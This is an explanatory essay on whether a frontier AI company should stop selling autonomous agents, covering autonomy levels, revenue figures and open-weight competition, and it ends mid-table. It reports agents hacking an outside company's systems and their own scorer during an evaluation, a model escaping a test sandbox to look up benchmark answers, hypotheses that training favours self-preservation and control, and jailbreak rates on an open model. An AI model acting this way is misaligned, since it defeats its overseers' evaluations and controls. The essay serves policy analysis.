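# Would it help if one AI company stopped offering autonomous agents?

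## What would it mean for an AI company to hold back agents, and why would it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. A chatbot, by contrast, writes an answer and then waits. Chatbot companies began to market agents as well in late 2024. Some are coding agents, which read, write, run and test software. Others can operate ordinary programs and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard, an ability called "computer use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

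Some critics of the shift to autonomous agents argue that a leading AI company should keep building strong models but not sell agents. Whether that would make anyone safer depends first on what exactly the company would hold back, and then on what the rest of the market does.

### From answering to acting

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer enters a discount code. A programmer using a chatbot gives it the relevant code and describes the fault. The chatbot returns an explanation and a corrected function. The programmer pastes the correction into the shop's software, runs the tests, sees that one now fails, and goes back to the chatbot with the error message. The programmer makes every change to the software and decides when the work is finished.

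With a coding agent, the programmer types a sentence describing the fault and can then leave the room. A program sends that sentence to the model with a list of tools for searching, opening and changing files and for running commands. The model's first output is a request to search for the word "discount". The program runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The next outputs are requests to open a file, edit it and run a test. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the text, and this repeats until the model's output marks the job as done.

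A model becomes an agent when it runs inside what engineers call a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop. The model itself can stay the same. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to two lines of code, which amount to "while there is reason to continue, execute the next step". Commercial scaffolds are far more elaborate, but anyone with access to a capable model can write a simple one.

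Sellers use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for systems that give one reply to one prompt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent products, uses a stricter definition. To be included, a system had to work with minimal oversight, break a high-level goal into parts, change things in its environment and adapt to loosely specified tasks. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and having write access to a computer.

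Nearly all of the 30 products relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Those three companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They mostly keep their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run it and modify it, and its developer cannot take back the downloaded copies.

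### How much control the user gives up

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI platform company Hugging Face sort systems into five levels by how much the model's output controls the program. The table's last column applies each level to the shop's tax fault.

| Level in Mitchell and colleagues | What the model's output determines | Who controls what | The tax fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The human controls everything | The program displays an explanation of the fault |
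| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Human: how functions work. System: when they run | The program forwards the report to the payments team |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Human: what functions do. System: how | The program searches the code once, using the model's search terms |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with what | Human: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | The program searches, edits and tests until the fault is gone |
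| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the program then runs | The system | The program also writes and runs a script that refunds past customers |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as users cede control. They examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For efficiency they found gains as well as risks, but for privacy, safety and security they found only growing risk. An early mistake can affect later steps, and operations that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. They single out the highest level of autonomy, at which a system writes and runs its own code and can open a breach that no developer foresaw. At lower levels, developers control the code that the system can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. They therefore argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents,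 and prefer "semi-autonomous" ones that leave a human some control.

This is a reasoned survey of product claims, case studies and earlier research, and it contains no accident rates by level. The top level is also hard to apply. Mitchell and colleagues define it by code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent routinely writes and runs new code, so whether it falls under their ban depends on how tight its constraints are.

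Users, meanwhile, have readily given up control. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stopped looking closely at what they approved. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and gave it more freedom as they gained experience. On several plans, Claude Code now skips the routine prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97 percent of prompts, and that the new mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Although Anthropic was testing a product it sells, its findings point to a weakness in the argument from control, since removing a person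 who approves nearly everything may not remove much of a safeguard.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the observer level, the most autonomous, the user can only watch and press an emergency stop. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before each action. If this is right, a company can hold back autonomy without building weaker models.

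### What a company could hold back

A company can start holding back agents when it trains its models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, describes how developers make current models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then train it by trial and error to reason through problems, to act in the world with tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. Bengio calls the training with tools "agentic training". A developer could leave it out, which would probably make the model a clumsier agent, though outsiders could still put a scaffold around it.

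A developer could also stop using its own agents internally for research, engineering and testing. A decision about sales would not affect this internal use, which produced one of the most alarming incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, recounts that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was scoring them.

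A company can delay a release or limit it to selected customers. OpenAI did both with GPT-5.6, which went first to "trusted partners" and reached the public on July 9, 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #77* that the US government had requested the limited preview so that it could assess the model's capabilities, so the decision was not OpenAI's alone.

A company can also sell agents with limits, such as fewer tools, required approval for consequential steps, or no access to money. Such limits can be short-lived. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By the end of that year, Staufer and colleagues had listed direct transactions among the features that made browser agents riskier than other kinds.

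The main question here concerns a different case, in which a company trains strong models and perhaps uses agents internally, but does not sell them. If the company still sold unrestricted access to the same model, other firms could add the scaffold and sell the agent themselves, as the makers of many products in the index already do. To have much effect, the company would have to forbid that use too, and watch for customers who ignored the ban. A developer that does this with no assurance that others will follow is exercising unilateral restraint.

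### The case for restraint

A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote. An agent can do harm without that person, and Staufer and colleagues give the example of one that hacks websites on its own. If a company withdraws its agents, a person again has to decide whether to act on the model's output. Buyers also can't easily judge the danger themselves. Only four of the 30 products in the index came with agent-specific safety evaluations, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

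Bengio's explanation of the 2026 incidents, offered as a set of hypotheses, gives a further reason to hold back agents. Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks, and afterwards the model goes on acting as if it were still being rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control over its circumstances help with almost any task, so training can favour these aims although nobody asked for them. Larger models that train for longer get better at finding the actions that earn rewards, including ones their developers would have forbidden. If these hypotheses hold, the misbehaviour will grow more severe as models improve, and experience with today's agents will be a poor guide to the next ones.

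Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add an argument from precaution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The worst outcome they consider is an irreversible loss of human control, possibly extending to extinction, and nobody can say how likely it is. They argue that for such risks, the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed, as it has in research on dangerous pathogens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells agents, also thinks a developer's restraint matters. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

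The case for holding back agents is easier to make if a company can do so without giving up most of what AI is good for. Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world rather than act in it. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build it, describes agency as depending on the range of actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. The plan is to restrict the actions and goals while raising the intelligence. In the 2025 design, one component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Human scientists could use the system to speed up their research, and AI researchers could use it to design more advanced systems. It could also serve as a guardrail around other companies' agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause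 harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

The latest version of the argument is mathematical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, start by labelling the training data, so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" become different statements. From these data they would train a predictor Q to satisfy

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x),

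where the right-hand side is the probability of statement y in context x for an ideal reasoner who has updated on all n examples. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses an answer. A scaffold with a guardrail then withholds any answer that would raise the predicted odds of harm, compared with staying silent, by more than a set amount.

To do serious damage despite this, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in training makes them more likely. Given these and other assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

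The proof covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent that someone builds on top of it. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the data labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it. The 2025 paper had already acknowledged that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal and feeding back what happened after each action, which amounts to adding a scaffold.

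No one can buy a Scientist AI yet, either. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, but Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction in November 2026. A company that held back agents today would be selling conventional models that answer questions. Those would be enough for many purposes. The shop's programmer would still get the tax fault fixed, but would have to do more copying and pasting.

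### The substitution objection

If one frontier developer stopped offering agents, its customers could still get them from a rival or build their own by putting a scaffold around an open-weight model. They would not have to accept much worse technology. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Demand would also remain. Bengio himself told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that competition selects for more autonomous systems and that only global coordination can stop it. On this view, the company that withdraws loses revenue and influence, while the world gets about as many agents as before, some of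 them from less careful suppliers. Whether this is right depends on how many users would move to another supplier, and on how much harm the replacement would do compared with the agent they had lost.

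## What would a company give up by not selling agents?

In 2024 a frontier developer would have given up almost no revenue by not selling agents, because it had hardly any to sell. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for 2024 was $386 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Agents brought in a good part of the increase, though estimating how much takes some work.

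### How agents became the main product

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on the customer's behalf. Anthropic had given developers a test version of computer use three months earlier, and it released a preview of Claude Code in February. OpenAI released a coding agent, Codex, in April, and Google released its own, Jules, in May. In July OpenAI included Operator's abilities in a broader product, ChatGPT agent. In 2026 the three companies again released agents one after another, this time for office work.

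| Kind of agent | First | Second | Third | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Code, February 2025 | Codex, April 2025 | Jules, May 2025 | 3 months |
| Browser and computer use | Operator, January 2025 | Anthropic's browser agent, August 2025 | Google's computer-use model, October 2025 | 9 months |
| Office work | Anthropic's Cowork, January 2026 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Google's Gemini agent, October 2026 | 9 months |

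These gaps are rough, because Anthropic's browser agent began as a small pilot and Google's computer-use model was a component for developers, not a finished product. Launch dates also show only when a rival had something to sell, not how well it competed. Codex, also a command-line tool, arrived two months after Claude Code but could not compete with it for a year. According to Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, OpenAI treated Codex as a research project and gave it few resources. In the first quarter of 2026, Codex had fewer than a million weekly users, less than a quarter as many as Claude Code.

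A better model and a desktop application then turned Codex around. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published in June, reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent of them were knowledge workers other than developers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. By late August the total had reached 20 million, according to DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

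Economics help explain why all three companies moved the same way. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites analysts who think language models are becoming a commodity. Competing models have similar abilities, any well-funded rival can copy an advance, and prices fall. Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, argues there that developers need revenue from applications to justify what they spend on data centres. Anthropic's results partly fit this account. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company that gave up agents and went back to selling answers would be selling in the part of the market where it's hardest to charge a premium.

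It would also have to remove agents from its existing products. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application in September 2026. A user can now start with a simple question and move on to a multi-step task in the same conversation.

### What coding agents earn

Most published revenue figures for Claude Code are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Patience (2026), in the industry analyst's newsletter *Patience on AI*, cautions that AI companies don't all calculate this number the same way. Annualised revenue is still the best guide to how fast the product grew.

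Claude Code passed $1 billion in November 2025, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's page. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives $2.5 billion for February 2026. DoNews puts it above $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. Growth then nearly stopped, with estimates from the tracking firm TickerTrends, cited by DoNews, staying between $14.3 billion and $15.1 billion from early July to August 10.

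The table compares these figures with Anthropic's total sales. The totals up to April come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the last total is the reported third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Period | Claude Code, annualised | Anthropic in total, annualised | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $1 billion | $9 billion | about 11% |
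| February 2026 | $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |
| April 2026 | $6–10 billion | $30 billion | 20–33% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $14.3–15.1 billion | $68 billion | 21–22% |

The April range is wide because sales were growing so quickly that the figure depends on which day is used. The last row is more reliable, although its numerator is an outside estimate.

Anthropic's total sales kept rising through the summer while Claude Code's stayed flat, so the growth must have come from other products. Some of those, such as Cowork, are also agents, and many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models. The Morningstar analyst who calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth also points to customers "deploying more agents to complete more steps". The share of Anthropic's sales that depends on agents is therefore at least Claude Code's 22 percent.

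OpenAI's dependence is harder to measure because there is no comparable revenue figure for Codex. The company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's projections for the quarter. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) that sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, and the company is using Codex to win more.

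Estimates of market share depend on what they count. Brookings cites the research firm CB Insights, which found in early 2026 that Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, the coding application Cursor and Claude Code together held over 70 percent of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares. That would give Claude Code about a quarter of the market. A Menlo Ventures survey of 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 found that Anthropic received 54 percent of spending on models for coding. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason to treat that number with care. But both findings can be true, because CB Insights counted tools while Menlo counted the models they run on, and Cursor runs largely on Claude. Both estimates predate most of Codex's growth.

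### What else goes with the product

Customers' use of agents produces useful training data. When a coding agent fixes the shop's tax fault, the session records each file it opened, each command it ran and whether the tests passed. Developers need such records to train agents, and customers supply them for far more kinds of software than a company's own staff could. Rivals also seem to value them. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that much of this came from distillation, in which a developer sends a competitor's model enormous numbers of queries and trains its own model on the answers. A company that used agents only internally would still collect some data, but from a narrower range of work.

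Sales also pay for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 times its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. Fried notes that its computing contracts last for years and require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave at any time. If sales fell suddenly, Anthropic would still owe much of the money.

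The company can't easily save money by training fewer models, either. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If Anthropic could no longer afford to train frontier models, it would soon start losing even the customers who never wanted an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic could pursue that plan by using agents only internally, but it would need another source of money.

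The change would affect staff pay. Rijo reports that Anthropic's stock-based compensation came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 people, or roughly $415,000 each in six months. If investors lowered their valuation of the company, competitors could outbid it for researchers. Some people might join because of its restraint, though it's hard to guess how many.

A company that sells no agents also has less influence over how agents work. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A developer without agent products could still propose standards, but it wouldn't have the large number of users that would make them worth adopting. It also couldn't decide when an agent should stop and ask for permission, which Anthropic does for Claude Code.

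A company that sold only models would become a supplier that agent sellers could replace. Google's Gemini agent, for example, currently chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job based on quality and cost. Patience observes that whoever makes this choice for businesses "owns the customer relationship".

### Why selling only the model may not count

If Anthropic closed Claude Code and Cowork, the number of agents in the world would hardly change. Google's agent and Cursor could still run on Claude, and the shop's programmer would switch to Cursor and have the same model fix the tax fault.

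Anthropic markets its models for building agents. In its prospectus, quoted by Rijo, it calls the Claude Platform "our comprehensive agentic development environment" and tells customers they get the same building blocks it uses for its own applications. Businesses that build on a model can be very large buyers. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Patience, reported that two customers provided around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. It isn't clear how much of their spending went on agents.

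If Anthropic decided to ban its customers' agents as well, it would have some practice to draw on. Its commercial terms bar anyone from using its services to build a competing product, and Brookings lists three occasions on which it cut off access:

- In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, the maker of a coding application, when OpenAI was about to buy the firm.
- In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch.
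- In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

However, the existing rule would not stop Cursor from building agents. It protects Anthropic's products from competition, and a company that sold no agents would have no agent product for Cursor to compete with. The company would need a new rule against agents, and that rule would have to define them. A ban on any use of tools would include a chatbot that looks up the weather, while a ban on "fully autonomous" systems would have to specify how tightly constrained a coding agent must be to be allowed, which is difficult to decide.

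Enforcement would also be incomplete. The 5 to 7 percent of revenue from forbidden uses shows that a determined customer can get past the present controls, at least for a time. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would have to help enforce the ban, and all three compete with Anthropic. Agents are easy to spot when customers use the standard interface, because each request includes a list of tools. But a scaffold can put the same list into ordinary text and extract the commands from the model's reply. The developer would then have to infer from the pattern of requests that a program was sending them, not a person.

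### What abstaining would cost Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic would be allowed to make this sacrifice. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a voting structure that would protect such a decision. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders who objected could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

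A rough estimate can start from Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, including $15 billion from Claude Code. If Anthropic withdrew only Claude Code, some users would move to Cursor and similar tools and go on paying for Claude indirectly. If half of the Claude Code revenue came back this way, Anthropic would lose $7.5 billion a year, and if none did, it would lose $15 billion. Withdrawing Cowork too would add to the loss, but probably by less than Claude Code. Rijo reports that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

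If Anthropic also banned its customers' agents, the loss would depend on how much of the other $53 billion pays for agent use. That share is unknown, but half to four fifths seems a reasonable guess. Agents use far more computing per user than chat does, as Huxiu notes, so customers who pay by usage pay more for them. The estimate also assumes that a tenth of the affected spending stays with Anthropic, as people go back to asking questions and pasting in the answers.

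| What Anthropic stops selling | Assumption | Sales lost per year | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code only | Half the spending returns through other firms' agents | $7.5 billion | 11% |
| Claude Code only | None returns | $15 billion | 22% |
| All agent use | Agents are half of other sales | about $37 billion | 55% |
| All agent use | Agents are four fifths of other sales | about $52 billion | 76% |

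Anthropic could probably afford to drop Claude Code. Its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent in the third quarter, which amounts to about $10 billion a year in operating profit before stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Losing $15 billion of sales would more than eliminate that profit if costs stayed the same, but costs would fall. Computing and infrastructure took 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter, and the company could first give up the capacity it rents on short contracts, which Nolan describes as much more expensive than the rest.

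A full ban would be far more serious. If Anthropic could cut none of its costs, it would fall $27 billion to $42 billion short each year. The $146.6 billion it had available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September would cover that for three and a half to five and a half years. Savings on computing would make the money last longer, but payments due under its long-term contracts could use it up sooner. Anthropic could survive for some time by selling only answers, but it would struggle to meet those commitments and pay to stay at the frontier.

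These figures also leave out growth. Anthropic's sales rose by 47 percent in the third quarter, and a company that left the market for a year would miss its share of any later growth. Google could make the same decision at a much smaller cost relative to its size, because it also has one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

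## How good are the agents that anyone can download?

A customer who lost Claude Code could switch to an agent from OpenAI or Google, and those companies could in principle agree to stop selling agents too. Open-weight models are harder to withdraw because people already have copies, which such an agreement would not affect. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models, which the public cannot download. It was roughly as capable as the best model Anthropic offered the public at the start of September.

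### From gpt-oss to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models suited to agent work began to arrive in the summer of 2025. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), dates Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-4.5, from its competitor Zhipu, to July. OpenAI's gpt-oss followed in August. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.0. The open model's main attraction was its small size, since its roughly 120 billion parameters fit into about 60 gigabytes of memory at four bits each.

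In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 and so passed GPT-5, but in the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

On coding tests the gap had narrowed sooner. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software faults to repair, much like the shop's tax fault. According to *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* (2026), a newsletter, the best open-weight model solved about 55 percent of them in early 2025, when the best closed model solved about 65 percent. By February 2026 the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 had reached 80.2 percent, against 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Brain Drip, a website about AI, gives MiniMax's price as $0.30 per million tokens of input and $1.10 per million of output, a tenth to a twentieth of what Claude Opus cost. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

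Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December. Moonshot AI launched it on October 23 and had made it available for download by November 4. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which agents carry out realistic jobs through a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 percent.

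DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had released V4.1-Flash in September. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reports that the model had the highest scores in DeepSeek's charts on tests of software engineering, hacking and office automation, but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions. Someone looking for a replacement agent would probably care more about the first three tests than about the science questions.

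### What it takes to run one

Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta had it fix bugs and add features in an iPhone app, and edit video, entirely on those machines. A programmer with the same equipment could have it repair the tax fault, and no AI company could see or stop the session.

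Kimi K3.1 Pro is too big to run on an ordinary computer. It has the same base as Kimi K3 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes. Most people who want a model of this size will pay a company to run it, and they usually have a choice of companies. Meta, for example, lists seven that host Muse Spark Open.

Price matters more for agents than for chatbots. A scaffold resends the whole session at every step, so much of the bill can be for text the model has already processed. Sellers discount this repeated text by different amounts. Franzen (2026) calculates the cost of having an agent reread 500,000 tokens a hundred times in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

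| Model | Weights | New input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Rereading 500,000 tokens 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $4 | $20 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $5 | $25 | $25 |

Kimi K3 costs 60 percent as much as Claude Opus 5, so the largest open-weight models are not always a bargain. DeepSeek's model is extremely cheap, though, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* ranks its October update second among large open-weight models. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold down competitors' prices without winning market share, because customers can threaten to switch.

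Users don't have to write a scaffold, either. DeepSeek (2026) lists OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, among the products that fully support V4.1-Flash. The company also makes its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, whose model, tools, storage and interface are all plug-ins that users can replace. 刘 reports that DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash specifically to work with different configurations of DeepSeek Harness.

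### How many months behind they are

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight release, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index that uses the same scale over time, and measures the lag from that day. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the Kimi weights. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows daily until the next strong release, so any single figure depends a good deal on when it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

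Epoch AI averaged the lag between open-weight and closed models over a longer period, January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date at which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months when the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

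Other estimates concern particular kinds of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails at it half the time. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones. Barry gives one estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another by the UK's AI Security Institute.

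| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict method |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
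| Semafor, on the AI Security Institute | Hacking | 4–7 months |

The lag is probably longer on private benchmarks because, as Epoch AI suggests, open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. A company's own software isn't in any public test, so a customer who switched might notice a bigger drop in quality than they would expect from Raschka's three-month figure. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that closed developers may have better unreleased models. That matters for judging who leads the field, but a customer choosing a replacement can't buy those models.

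The gap between open and closed models is easier to see on long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, less than one percentage point separated the best of each in early 2026. In Mozilla's data, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, completed half of the tasks that take a person about 12 hours. A lag of 4.4 months, about the same as in Epoch AI's general index, implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. The best open-weight model would therefore complete half of the tasks that take a person about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that either kind will do for jobs under eight hours. A customer who needs ten-hour jobs done would notice the difference, but one who needs the tax fault fixed probably would not.

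It is unclear whether the gap is closing. According to Mozilla, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts warrant caution. In June 2026 the hosting company Doubleword extended the trend on one benchmark and predicted, half in jest, that the lag would reach zero around December 3 (*Prediction*, 2026). Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

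### Why nobody can take a release back

When OpenAI or Anthropic finds a dangerous flaw in a model, it can change the model on its servers for every customer. It can also close a customer's account. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that an open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded the files. This matters in practice because open-weight agents also misbehave. Constantin mentions that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Even if Moonshot trains that tendency out of its next model, it can't remove it from the copies of K3 that people already have.

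Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model that anyone can download. A closed developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters on its servers that check inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model gets the trained refusals but can leave out the filters. The refusals depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does, so further training on examples of compliance can weaken or erase them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for its open release, which may stop casual misuse but can't prevent retraining.

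An attacker often doesn't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques on GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August 2026. The techniques worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, but others have also found GLM-5.3 to be good at hacking.

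Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the corrected version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions. A user could have lost files and passwords just by opening the wrong web page. The computing for the attack cost about $1,000.

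Both tests measured what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, not what they have done. Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors, but note that defenders can use it too.

Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, and it also trained a version without this restriction for comparison. Constantin gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

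| Model | Tasks solved |
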